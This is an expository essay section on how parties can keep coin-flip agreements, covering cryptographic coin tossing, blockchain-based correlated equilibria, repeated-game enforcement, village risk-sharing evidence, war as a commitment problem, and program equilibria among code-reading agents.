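Without a judge, the parties might try to reveal the result gradually, so that neither learns it much before the other. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that this can reduce the bias but can't eliminate it. If one party quits and the other must still settle on heads or tails, at least one party can bias the other's result by choosing when to quit, however good the cryptography. Moran and colleagues give the minimum bias as 1/(8*r* + 2) for a toss with *r* rounds of messages. With ten rounds, a cheat can make either heads or tails come up at least 51.2% of the time.

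Cleve's proof relies on the fallback result that each party would use, at each stage, if the other stopped responding. Before the parties exchange any messages, their fallbacks are independent, so if they are fair they match only half the time. At the end of a completed toss they always match. Some message must therefore make them noticeably more likely to match, and a cheat can exploit this. A cheat that wants heads sends one more message before quitting if its own fallback is heads, and quits immediately if its fallback is tails. Cleve shows that the average bias over all attacks of this kind is at least of order 1/*r*, so at least one attack must produce that much bias.

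Cleve's theorem concerns tosses that neither side can bias in either direction, so it is consistent with the rule that a quitter loses. Under that rule, Alice can still bias the toss by quitting after she has won, but only against herself. The rule is good enough when the parties want opposite results and somebody enforces it.

Repeating Blum's toss many times and letting the majority decide reduces the bias. If one party quits, the other uses random bits for the remaining tosses. The quitter can thus cancel only one toss that it has seen go against it, and a single toss seldom changes the majority. With 101 tosses, it can do so only if the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Over *r* rounds, the bias is proportional to 1/√*r*. This was the best anyone had achieved until Moran and colleagues found a protocol with a bias of about 1/(4*r*), roughly twice the theoretical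 minimum. It relies on a secret round that neither party can identify. A cheat knows nothing about the result before that round and cannot change it by quitting afterwards.

Adding a neutral third participant can remove the problem. Moran and colleagues note that completely fair protocols exist if most parties are honest and can broadcast messages to everyone. The divorced couple could therefore ask a friend to join the toss, as long as the friend doesn't side with a cheat. Beimel, Omri and Orlov explain in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that Cleve's limit applies again if half or more of the parties may be malicious.

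Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, describe idealised physical envelopes that stay sealed for a set time and then reveal their contents unchanged. With such envelopes, neither party can learn the result and withhold it from the other. A party can still quit before the envelopes open, but it gains nothing because it doesn't yet know whether it has lost.

### Replacing the mediator

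The mediator's plan in Game B is worth 10/3 to each agent only if the recommendations stay private, so a public toss can't replace the mediator. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000) that two agents can produce such private recommendations themselves. The paper illustrates the benefit with a game that has the same payoffs as Game B.

The result of Dodis and colleagues depends on limits to what the agents can compute. Bárány had shown that two agents with unlimited computing power can't improve on lotteries over Nash equilibria by talking beforehand, so in Game B they can't both expect more than 3. Dodis and colleagues assume that neither agent can break the encryption in a reasonable time, except with negligible probability. Under that assumption, a conversation before the game can give the agents the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium.

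For Game B, the protocol starts with a list of the three joint actions (x1, x2), (y1, x2) and (y1, y2). Agent 1 shuffles the list, encrypts each action separately and sends the encrypted list to agent 2. The encryption is randomized, so the two copies of x2 look different, as do the two copies of y1. Agent 2 picks one of the three pairs without being able to read it.

Agent 2 now has to return the pair without revealing to agent 1 which pair it picked or what agent 2's action is. The encryption allows anyone to add a number to an encrypted message without decrypting it. Agent 2 adds zero to the first item, which leaves agent 1's action unchanged but makes the encrypted version unrecognisable. It adds a secret random number to the second item, which disguises its own action. Agent 1 decrypts both. The first is the action it should play, and the second looks like a random number, which it sends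 back. Agent 2 subtracts its secret number and learns its own action. At each step, the agents also supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that they have followed the rules and reveals nothing else.

Agent 1 learns its action before agent 2 does, so it could quit if it dislikes that action. Dodis and colleagues stress that cryptography can't force an agent to behave honestly, because even an agent caught cheating chooses its own move in the game. They deter quitting by having the other agent threaten to play the strategy that holds the quitter to its security level. In Game B that level is 1, while the worst recommendation, y1 for agent 1 or x2 for agent 2, is worth 2.5. Neither agent therefore gains by quitting if it believes the threat.

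### When the threat is empty

A threat may not be believable if carrying it out would hurt the punisher. In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen aimed to exclude such empty threats. Game theorists usually do this by requiring a perfect equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best reply at every stage, but that is too strict for cryptography. For any encrypted message, some short program happens to contain the answer, so no general strategy is the best response to every message. Gradwohl and colleagues require only that no agent could gain from a deviation that would leave the other agent better off not carrying out its threat.

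Under their own protocol, if one agent quits, the other switches to the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the quitter, and has no reason to abandon it. But the protocol covers only lotteries over Nash equilibria, and only when no other such lottery is better for both agents. In Game B it can implement the public toss, worth 3 to each agent, but not the private plan worth 10/3.

In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (2013), Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen found that a private plan can work without empty threats if and only if every recommendation is worth at least as much to the agent that receives it as that agent's worst Nash equilibrium. The private plan for Game B meets this condition, because its worst recommendation is worth 2.5 and each agent's worst Nash equilibrium is worth 1.

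In Nau and McCardle's four-action game, the only Nash equilibrium, (D, d), is worth 7 to each agent. If a mediator draws evenly from six joint actions, every recommendation is worth 7.5 to the agent who receives it, so neither agent gains by quitting to play (D, d). Now suppose the mediator chooses (A, c) with probability 2/7 and each of the other five with probability 1/7. The agents would still obey a mediator, and before the draw agent 1 would expect about 7.14 and agent 2 about 7.86. But when agent 1 is told to play A, it expects only (10 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 6.67, so it will quit if it can get 7 from (D, d) instead.

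Agent 2 could threaten to respond by choosing at random among a, b and c, which would limit agent 1's payoff to 6. But agent 1's best reply would be D, and agent 2 would then get 6 from carrying out the threat rather than 7 from playing d, so agent 1 has no reason to believe the threat.

In this game, the agents can use the plan with equal probabilities. But Hubáček and colleagues prove that, for every number of actions from four upwards, there is a game with a mediated plan that both agents prefer to any Nash equilibrium, where neither that plan nor any other with the same payoffs passes the test. They build each game by adding an action for each agent to a smaller one. The enlarged game has a single Nash equilibrium, which is worth less than the plan's average but more than its worst recommendation. A mediator can still carry out the plan because it tells the agents their parts without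 giving either a chance to stop the draw halfway.

### Drawing recommendations on a blockchain

*Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025) adds cash deposits, held by a smart contract, to the cryptography. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers, so no single party can alter how it runs. Two players, Alice and Bob, each pay a deposit before the draw. The contract coordinates the draw and determines who gets the deposits back.

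In Game B, Alice, as agent 1, first gets a secret random number from a *random beacon*. She can't alter the number, and she can later prove where it came from. She uses it to choose x1 with probability 1/3 or y1 with probability 2/3, then prepares a list of actions for Bob. If she drew y1, Bob must play x2 or y2 with equal probability, so she lists both. If she drew x1, he must play x2, and she lists it twice because Bob could infer her draw from a list with only one entry. She shuffles the list, and Bob takes one entry by *oblivious transfer*, which prevents Alice from learning which entry he took and Bob from reading the other.

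After both have played, they reveal their secrets and Bob checks Alice's list for cheating. If Alice drew y1, she could have filled the list with x2 and then played x1, which would give her 5 instead of the 2.5 she expected from an honest draw. Bob would discover the fraud and claim her deposit, so a deposit worth more than 2.5 is enough to deter her if she cares about the money. In a second version of the protocol, Alice has to supply a short zero-knowledge proof that her list is correct, and Bob checks it before he plays.

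The protocol removes the mediator, but the players still have to trust the blockchain and the beacon. If the beacon colluded with Bob, he could learn Alice's action before choosing his own. The proposed safeguard is for Alice to run the beacon's contract herself.

An honest draw costs about $4.30 in transaction fees when Ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, is priced at $3,100. In Game B, private recommendations give the two players together 2/3 of a unit of payoff more than a public toss, so the fee is worth paying only if a unit is worth more than about $6.45. A disputed draw costs more. Its total cost rises with the length of Bob's list under the first version but stays at $14.12 under the second, so the second is cheaper for lists of 578 entries or more. The paper's conclusion gives $12.14 instead of $14.12. The $14.12 figure is consistent with adding the cost of checking a disputed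 proof to the cost of an honest draw.

These deposits punish a player who cheats in the draw or holds it up, but not one who ignores the result. In Game B, the players don't need a penalty for that, because each wants to follow its recommendation. But if two agents used the contract for Game A's toss and the coin landed heads, Agent 1 would learn that it was supposed to play x1, play y1 anyway, and get its deposit back in full. To hold Agent 1 to x1, the agents would need a separate deposit that Agent 1 would lose by playing y1.

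The draw would at least give an enforcer a reliable record of the toss. The secrets the agents reveal after playing would show that the coin had landed heads, and therefore that agent 1 had broken the agreement.

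## Why the loser may break the deal, and what holds it in place

Even with a fair coin and a reliable record of the toss, the loser in Game A gains 1 by breaking the deal. If no enforcer punishes a breach, the loser will keep the deal only if breaking it means losing something else, often later deals with the same partner.

### When later deals are worth more than a breach

Suppose the agents play Game A round after round. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next round, or both. A gain of 1 in every future round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) now. This is 1 if δ is ½, and 9 if δ is 0.9.

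Let *g* be what the loser gains now by breaking the deal. Let *V* be its expected payoff per round if the deal continues, and *B* its payoff per round after a breach. The loser complies if

$$g \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(V - B)$$

The agents also have to agree on what follows a breach. In Game A they can agree to play (y1, y2) forever. This is the harshest possible threat, and it is believable because (y1, y2) is a Nash equilibrium.

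If the agents toss a fair coin every round, the loser gains 1 by breaking the deal but then gets 1 per round instead of an expected 3. It complies if 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3. The winner gets 6 and has no reason to break the deal.

The agents could also take turns, with each giving way every other round. An agent whose turn it is to give way gets 0 this round, 6 the next, and so on, which is worth 6δ/(1 − δ²). Breaking the arrangement gives it 1 in every round, worth 1/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if 6δ ≥ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/5.

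If the agents always play (x1, x2), each gets 2 per round. Either could take 6 now and get 1 per round afterwards, so neither gains by deviating when 4 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 4/5.

| Arrangement in Game A | Average payoff per round | Gain from a breach now | Smallest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 3 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Fair coin every round | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always (x1, x2) | 2 | 4 | 4/5 |

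Mutual restraint is the hardest deal to sustain because either agent can gain 4 by breaking it in any round, and would then lose only 1 per round under the punishment. With the coin, only the loser of the toss gains by breaking the deal. It gains 1 immediately and then loses an average of 2 per round. Taking turns gives the same average payoff as the coin, but an agent that gives way is certain to get 6 in the next round, whereas the loser of a toss might lose again. This difference matters most to an impatient agent.

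Agents who take turns can still toss a coin once to decide who goes first, and alternate from then on.

If the coin is weighted, the agent less likely to win must be more patient. An agent that wins each toss with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 6*p* per round, and it will accept a loss only if δ ≥ 1/(6*p*). With δ = ½ and no binding contract, the agent needs at least a 1/3 chance of winning, whereas a binding contract could give it as little as a 1/6 chance.

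The deal fails if the agents know which round is the last. In that round the loser has no future deals to protect, so both agents play y. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so they play y in that round too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The deal can therefore hold only if the agents always think another round may follow. If they don't discount the future for any other reason, the fair-coin deal holds only if the chance of another round is at least one in three each time.

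Repetition can also make a coin unnecessary. In Game B, the compromise (y1, x2) gives each agent 4, and either agent can gain 1 by abandoning it. If the agents respond to a breach by playing the equilibrium that gives the breaker 1 from then on, the breaker loses 3 per round, so the compromise holds if δ ≥ 1/4.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein excluded these considerations by assuming that every negotiation stands alone. Suppose instead that the same two agents face a new pair of stacks every round and use the multi-plan deal, in which the loser helps the winner. The loser saves 2 by walking away. If the goals are worth 10 and the agents then fall back on a plain toss, each later round is worth 1 to the loser instead of 3. The loser therefore keeps the deal if 2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ ½. This threshold is the same for any goals worth at least 8. If the goals are worth only 5, neither agent would reverse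 a stack alone and the deal is worth ½ per round, so the threshold rises to 4/5.

### Better terms for the agent that wants to leave

Agents who are too impatient for a fair coin can still use a coin if they improve the loser's odds next time. Suppose the first toss in Game A is fair, and after that the loser of each round wins the next with probability *r*. Let *L* and *W* be the total values of the deal to an agent that has just lost and one that has just won, counting the current round. The two agents always share 6 per round, so

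$$L + W = \frac{6}{1-\delta}, \qquad L = \delta\,[\,rW + (1-r)L\,]$$

The loser complies if *L* is at least 1/(1 − δ), which works out as

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+4r}$$

The threshold for δ is 1/3 with a fair coin (*r* = ½) and 1/5 with taking turns (*r* = 1). If δ is 1/4, the deal fails with a fair coin but holds with a coin that gives the last loser a 3/4 chance of winning. Before the first toss, each agent still expects an average of 3 per round.

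Economists develop the same idea in the theory of *limited commitment*, which studies long-term arrangements that any party can leave. In an early paper, *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988), a worker who dislikes risk agrees on a wage with an employer who doesn't mind risk. The worker can quit and take the going market wage, and the employer can hire someone else at that wage. The best contract keeps the wage fixed until one side would rather leave, then changes it just enough to keep that side.

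Much of the later work is about households that help each other through bad years. The harvest takes the place of the coin toss, with one household getting a good harvest and the other a poor one. The household with the good harvest has a reason to leave, because the arrangement requires it to give something up. In Game A, the loser of the toss is the one who must give something up.

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives an example in which equal sharing fails. Two people have a total income of 1 in each period, and a fair draw gives all of it to one of them. The value of an income is its square root, so both would prefer a steady ½ to an even chance of 1 or nothing. The discount factor is ½. If the lucky person shares equally now and in future, the arrangement is worth about 1.41 to them. If they keep everything and never share again, they get a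 value of 1 now and an expected value of ½ in each later period, worth 1.5 in total after discounting, so they will refuse to share equally.

A smaller gift solves the problem. If the lucky person gives up 0.36 and keeps 0.64, they get a utility of 0.8 now and an average of 0.7 per period afterwards. This is worth exactly 1.5, the same as breaking the deal, so 0.36 is the most they will give. The average of 0.7 is close to the 0.707 from equal sharing and well above the 0.5 from no sharing.

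The lucky party can also get better terms later. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, studied arrangements in which a gift depends only on current incomes. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, show that households can share more risk if gifts also depend on what happened before. Under their rule, the terms of sharing stay the same while both households are willing to stay. If one would leave, the terms move in its favour just enough to keep it in the arrangement, and the new terms last until one of the households would leave under them.

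In one of their examples, two households normally earn the same income, and each has a 10% chance per period of losing half of it. If δ is above 0.965, they eventually share all their risk. If it is below 0.855, they share none. Between these values, when household 1 has a loss, household 2 gives it something, but less than full sharing would require, and household 1 pays household 2 a constant part of its income in the following periods. This looks like a loan, except that if household 1 has another loss, household 2 makes the same transfer again and the old balance no longer matters.

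Patience determines whether such partial arrangements eventually lead to full sharing. According to Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, sufficiently patient people always do better in the long run by sharing fully, while less patient people can never do better than incomplete sharing.

### Evidence from villages and the laboratory

Ligon and colleagues tested their theory on six years of survey data from three villages in southern India, with 34 to 36 households in each. If the households in a village shared all their risk, a household's share of the village's consumption would not depend on its share of income. But when a household's share of income changed, its share of consumption changed by an average of 28% of that amount in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara.

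When Ligon and colleagues fitted their model to these changes, it predicted responses of about 12.5% in the first two villages and 13% in the third. They describe this as very much in line with the data. That is true of Shirapur and Kanzara, but in Aurepalle the prediction is less than half the actual response. The model also predicted more inequality between households than there was. When they fitted it to the level of consumption instead, it matched inequality better but predicted almost no response to income. They left savings out of the estimates, although recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times recorded consumption.

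The theory also predicts that, in a large group, a household's consumption will respond more to a gain in income than to a loss, because households usually want to leave after a gain. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, a later paper, reports that the data don't show this difference. The theory fits the data better if households share risk in groups much smaller than a village, where it predicts equal responses to gains and losses.

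The villagers may also have helped one another out of affection or habit. A laboratory can exclude some of these motives by pairing strangers who stay anonymous. *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment* (Charness and Genicot, 2008) reports an experiment in which each member of a pair had a fixed income, and a random draw gave one of them 200 extra units in every round. Either could then give money to the other, but they couldn't talk or make agreements. After each round, the pair had an 80% or 90% chance of continuing. Participants were paid for one round, drawn at random at the end, so a partner's generosity in one round could not make up for a bad result in another.

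Participants who received the extra 200 gave away 23.7 units on average when the chance of continuing was 80%, and 49.5 units when it was 90%. Each condition had only three sessions, but the average was higher in every 90% session than in any 80% session, which would happen by chance one time in twenty.

Charness and Genicot also calculated how much participants should have given, based on a separate measure of their attitude to risk. For pairs with equal fixed incomes, where full sharing meant a gift of 100, the results were:

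| | 80% chance of continuing | 90% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More risk-averse, predicted gift | 12 | 100 |
| More risk-averse, median gift | 20 | 70 |
| Less risk-averse, predicted gift | 0 | 31 |
| Less risk-averse, median gift | 15 | 20 |

The gifts changed in the direction the theory predicts, but by less. Generosity might explain why people gave 15 when the theory predicted nothing, but it doesn't explain why they gave more when the pair was more likely to continue. Participants also gave less when an earlier gift from their partner had fallen short of what they expected.

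Based on the theory, Charness and Genicot expected larger gifts when one partner had a fixed income of 120 and the other 20, but the average gift fell from 47.5 with equal incomes to 34.2 with unequal ones. They suggest that people may find it easier to identify with an equal, or to settle on a fair gift when incomes are equal. Either explanation would be a problem for coin-flip deals between unequal parties, because the compliance condition accounts for neither.

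Charness and Genicot summarise a field experiment by Barr and Genicot in Zimbabwe, in which villagers could join a group that would share winnings equally, then chose a lottery to play. In some villages, members had to share. In others, they could keep their own winnings, and no one would announce that they had done so. When members had to share, more people joined, the groups were larger and people chose riskier lotteries. The option of leaving after the draw therefore discouraged people from joining, as the theory would suggest.

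### Deposits

Agents who may never meet again can each put up a deposit that they lose if they break the deal. Like a fine, the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from a breach. That gain is 1 for Game A's toss, 2 for the multi-plan deal and 4 for always playing (x1, x2). In the block problem where the agents toss for the harder job, the deposit must also be at least 4, because the loser could save four operations by ignoring the result. Game B's public toss needs no deposit.

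Deposits and future deals can work together. Ligon and colleagues add a direct penalty to their compliance condition, to represent things like social stigma or a reprimand from the village council. With a deposit *D* as the penalty, the condition becomes

$$g \le D + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(V - B)$$

With δ = 1/5, the future of Game A's coin deal is worth only ½ to the loser, too little to prevent a breach that gains 1. A deposit of ½ makes up the difference. A deposit of 1 is enough even when everyone knows which round is last, so it also stops the deal from unravelling. The agents can reuse the deposit each round and take it back at the end.

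The agents still have to decide who holds the deposits. If each gives the other a deposit of 1, an agent that breaks the deal loses its own deposit but can keep the other's, so the deposits don't deter it. Each agent could instead hand over something that only it values. Otherwise, the agents need a third party that can see both the toss and what they do, and that won't steal the deposits.

A shared fund can be hard to protect. Bold and Dercon (2009), in *Contract Design in Insurance Groups*, studied funeral societies in six Ethiopian villages. Some societies collect premiums in advance and save them, while others collect money only after a death. In their calculations, the societies with savings need stronger enforcement, so less cohesive groups prefer to collect only after a death. Ligon and colleagues find a similar problem with stored wealth. A household that may later want to leave can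 use it to post a bond with its neighbours, but a household with a large store of its own may find leaving more attractive.

### Contracts with a price for leaving

A deposit large enough to prevent every breach also prevents breaches that could benefit both agents. Suppose that after losing the toss in the multi-plan deal, agent 2 gets an outside offer worth 10, which it can accept only if it stops helping. If it stays, it ends with −2 and agent 1 ends with 8, for a total of 6. If it leaves, it gets 10 and agent 1, working alone, gets 2, for a total of 12. Both could therefore be better off if agent 2 left and paid agent 1 for its loss.

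Sandholm and Lesser's *leveled commitment contracts* allow this by letting a party leave if it pays the other a set price. If the price here is 6, agent 1 still ends with 8, and agent 2 ends with 4 instead of −2. Without the offer, agent 2 would save only 2 by leaving, which is less than the price, so it would stay. If the price equals the harm done to the other agent, an agent has reason to leave only when it would gain more than the other would lose.

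Sandholm and Lesser found that agents may wait too long to leave. An agent that wants to get out does better if the other party leaves first, because it is then free, pays nothing and collects the other's payment. For example, suppose a contract is worth 6 to each of two agents, and either can leave by paying the other 6. Each has an even chance of privately receiving an offer worth 16, and both must decide at the same time whether to leave. If both leave, their payments cancel out. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent leaves. An agent with an offer then expects

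$$16q + 10(1-q) \ \text{ from leaving}, \qquad 22q + 6(1-q) \ \text{ from staying}$$

Staying is better if *q* is above 0.4. If both agents always left when they had an offer, *q* would be 0.5 and each would prefer to wait. In equilibrium, an agent with an offer leaves only 80% of the time, which lowers *q* to 0.4. Sandholm and Lesser show that leveled commitment can still raise every party's expected payoff despite this strategic waiting, and can allow some deals that would be impossible under full commitment.

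A coin-flip deal gives less reason to wait, because everyone knows who lost. The loser of Game A's toss can't hope that the winner will pay to leave, since the winner is getting 6. Waiting becomes a problem again if the winner may also get outside offers.

### Changing the deal by consent

Instead of reneging, a loser may try to *renegotiate*, which means replacing the agreement with a new one that everyone, including the winner, accepts.

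After heads in Game A, agent 2 is due 6, the most it can get in the game. Agent 1 would like another toss, but agent 2 has no reason to accept one. In the multi-plan deal, the winner is due 8 and would also refuse. The winner would refuse whenever each result of the toss is *efficient*, meaning that no change would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

If a toss gives a prize to the agent that values it less, the loser can offer to buy it at a price that leaves both better off. The sale harms nobody, so the original deal doesn't need to prevent it.

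Renegotiation is more dangerous after a breach. The threat in Game A was to play (y1, y2) forever, which gives each agent 1 per round. Once an agent has broken the deal, both would do better to forgive it and return to tossing, which gives each an expected 3 per round. But if the loser expects forgiveness, it can take its extra 1 and lose nothing, so the threat no longer works. Limiting the punishment to one round doesn't solve this, since both agents would still prefer to skip that round, and it raises the required δ from 1/3 to 1/2.

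The agents can avoid this with a punishment that the victim likes. Ligon and colleagues suggest that, instead of going back to not sharing, the households switch to the efficient arrangement that is worst for the one that broke the deal. The other household then gets the best terms it can, so it won't agree to change them.

In Game A, the agents could require an agent that breaks the deal to give way in the next round without a toss, and then return to tossing. Breaking the deal gains an agent 1 now but gives it 0 in the next round instead of an expected 3, so it complies if 1 ≤ 3δ. It must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it refuses, it gains 1 again but has to give way in the following round, where it loses another expected 3, so the condition is the same. This milder punishment therefore works for any δ of at least 1/3, as the permanent one did. The victim gets 6 in the punishment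 round, so it has no reason to forgive early.

Agents can also bargain over a deposit. Suppose the holder keeps forfeited deposits. An agent that breaks the deal could offer the victim half of its deposit to tell the holder that nothing went wrong. With a deposit of 1, the breaker would then lose only ½, which is too little to secure Game A's toss, so the agents would need a deposit of 2. If the forfeited deposit goes to the victim instead, the two have nothing to gain by hiding the breach.

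### Drawing lots instead of going to war

States sometimes fight over things they cannot easily divide, such as which prince will sit on a throne. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why they don't reach a settlement that spares both sides the losses of war. Fearon was not convinced that some issues simply allow no compromise, because states can usually make side payments or link one issue to another, and in principle they could take turns or choose among the possible settlements at random.

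Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs them *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ respectively, so A expects *p* − *c*ᴬ. If they instead draw lots and give A the same probability *p* of winning, A expects *p*, and B also saves the cost of the war. Both prefer the lottery before the draw, just as both agents in Game A prefer the coin.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility doesn't explain war by itself. Even when two states can't divide the prize, both would prefer some lottery to fighting, but they have no way to commit themselves to accept the result.

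If state A loses the draw, it gets 0 by accepting and *p* − *c*ᴬ by going to war after all. It accepts only if *c*ᴬ is at least *p*. By the same reasoning, B accepts a loss only if *c*ᴮ is at least 1 − *p*. Both can be true only if

$$c_A + c_B \ge 1$$

The war must therefore cost the two states together at least as much as the prize is worth. Dividing the prize would avoid this problem. If A could take a share *p* and leave the rest to B, each would always have more than it expected from fighting, and no later event would make either a loser.

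A state that loses a coin flip has as many soldiers as it had before, so it may still be able to contest the result. War is also a kind of lottery, but a decisive war can leave the loser too weak to do so.

Repeated dealings could also help keep states to the deal. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 1 in every period, and war reduces each state's payoff by 0.2. Each then expects 0.5 from drawing lots and 0.3 from war. A state that loses the draw gets nothing if it accepts the result, so it gains 0.3 by fighting. If fighting now means that they will also fight over every later prize, it loses 0.2 in each later period. It therefore accepts the result if 0.3 ≤ 0.2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.6, where δ is the discount factor.

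This calculation assumes that the prize doesn't change the balance of power. Fearon pointed out that some disputed prizes, such as strategically important territory, also make their owner stronger in later bargaining. A state that lost such a prize in a draw could expect worse terms in every later dispute, so the promise of future draws would give it less reason to accept the result. A powerful outside state could guarantee the draw or hold a deposit, but only if both sides believed it would act against whichever of them lost and broke the deal.

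## Agents built to keep their agreements

Two agents with no enforcer, no deposits and no future dealings can still keep a coin-flip deal if each can tell beforehand that the other will comply after losing. People can rarely prove this about themselves, but it is easier for computer programs, because anyone who has a program's source code can try to work out what it will do.

### Programs that read each other

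*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's version of a game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. A computer runs the programs, and each program can compare its own text with the others' before selecting an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

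In the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. For the coin-flip deal in Game A, the program also needs to know which agent it is playing for and how the coin landed:

```
inputs: other_program, role, coin

if other_program = this_program:
    if (role = 1 and coin = heads) or (role = 2 and coin = tails):
        play x
    else:
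        play y
else:
    play y
```

If both agents hand in this program, they play (x1, y2) on heads and (y1, x2) on tails, so each expects 3. If agent 1 hands in anything else, agent 2's program plays y2 however the coin lands, so agent 1 gets at most 1: 0 if it plays x1 and 1 if it plays y1. Under an ordinary unenforced agreement, an agent that secretly planned to play y on both results could expect 3.5. Here, agent 1 would have to write that plan into its program, and agent 2's program would respond by playing y2 on both results.

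The agents must hand in their programs before the toss. If they waited until the coin had landed heads, agent 1 would hand in a program that always plays y. Agent 2 plays y2 on heads whether or not it trusts agent 1, so agent 1 would lose nothing by revealing that it would renege. This problem doesn't arise with mutual restraint, where two agents that agree on (x1, x2) get 2 each if their programs match and at most 1 if they don't. No later event gives either agent a reason to want a different program.

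### What a shared coin adds

Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can reach any payoffs the players could produce by choosing strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least its security level. His programs can randomise, but each makes its own draw, and he leaves mixtures of programs for further study. In Game A, the best equal payoff from separate draws is 7/3. Reading the other program doesn't raise this, because its text gives the odds of each action, not the result of the draw. If both programs receive the result of the same coin flip, they can each get 3.

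Agents without a trusted third party could agree to use the same natural source of randomness for the coin flip, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Alternatively, each agent could write a secret random number into its program, and the programs could add the two numbers, as Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices do. The programs would then have to ignore those numbers when comparing texts, because otherwise two honest programs would almost never match.

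Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that depend on this comparison extremely fragile, because if two people write slightly different versions of the same program, the programs will defect against each other. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the same happens if one programmer works in C++ and the other in Python. In Game A, one extra blank line could reduce both payoffs from 3 to 1.

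### Programs that run each other

A sturdier program would base its choice on what the other program does, regardless of how it was written. Running the other program is the obvious way to find out, but if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop by making his program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies that program's move. Two such programs may run each other many times, but eventually one of the copies cooperates immediately, so every program above it in the chain cooperates too. Oesterheld compares this to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

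In Game A, a program that always plays y against this copier gets 6 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 5ε, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual restraint if ε is below 1/5. However, a program that plays y one time in three does better than restraint. When ε is tiny, the copier also plays y about one time in three, on a separate draw, and each agent expects about 7/3, which is the most they can both get with separate draws.

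Oesterheld's program also has trouble with more than two players, because if it ran two opponents and each of them ran two more, the number of copies could grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it removes numbers from the front of the sequence and runs all the programs, including itself, on the rest. This produces a history of imaginary earlier rounds, and the program acts as it would in a real repeated game with that history.

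Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the programs work through two imaginary rounds before the real one. The first number in play can also serve as the coin for that round. Suppose it gives heads in both imaginary rounds and tails in the real one. Agent 1 then has to play x1 and get 0 in each imaginary round before it can win the real toss. If its program would renege after a loss, agent 2's program detects this and plays y2 in the real round. Agent 1's program can't keep the agreement only in the imaginary rounds, because its input doesn't show whether a round is real.

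Cheating still works when there are no imaginary rounds, or when the cheat happens to win all of them. A program that always plays y therefore expects

$$1 + \frac{5\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

which is about 1.45 when ε is 0.1. Cooper and colleagues prove that payoffs in this setting match the average payoffs of a repeated game in which each round has a 1 − ε chance of leading to another. In the repeated version of Game A, the fair coin needed a discount factor of at least 1/3. The programs can therefore keep the deal for any ε up to 2/3, although they meet only once.

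With shared randomness, these programs can reach any payoffs that a lottery over joint actions can produce, for any number of players, as long as every player gets more than its security level. With more than two players, Cooper and colleagues define the security level as the lowest payoff the others can force on a player when they randomise separately. The programs treat any use of private random numbers as a possible breach, so a player can't cheat and pass it off as the result of a private draw. If ε is small, the programs would take infinite time on average if they repeated identical simulations, but they finish in reasonable time if they store and reuse the results.

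Cooper and colleagues also show what the players lose without the shared sequence, using an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces and each gets 10 if all cooperate. If the first pirate runs off with some of the gold, he gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he runs off three-quarters of the time, and his program does the same thing in every imaginary round as in the real one. Each of the others notices at most three-quarters of the time, and because their draws are separate, often only one of them hires the lawyer. The first pirate then averages 10.75. If they respond by running off too, he still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that a wide class of simulation-based programs can sustain 10 each with shared randomness but not without it.

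### Programs that look for proofs

A program can try to prove what another program will do instead of running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach using provability logic. One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that the other program will cooperate with it.

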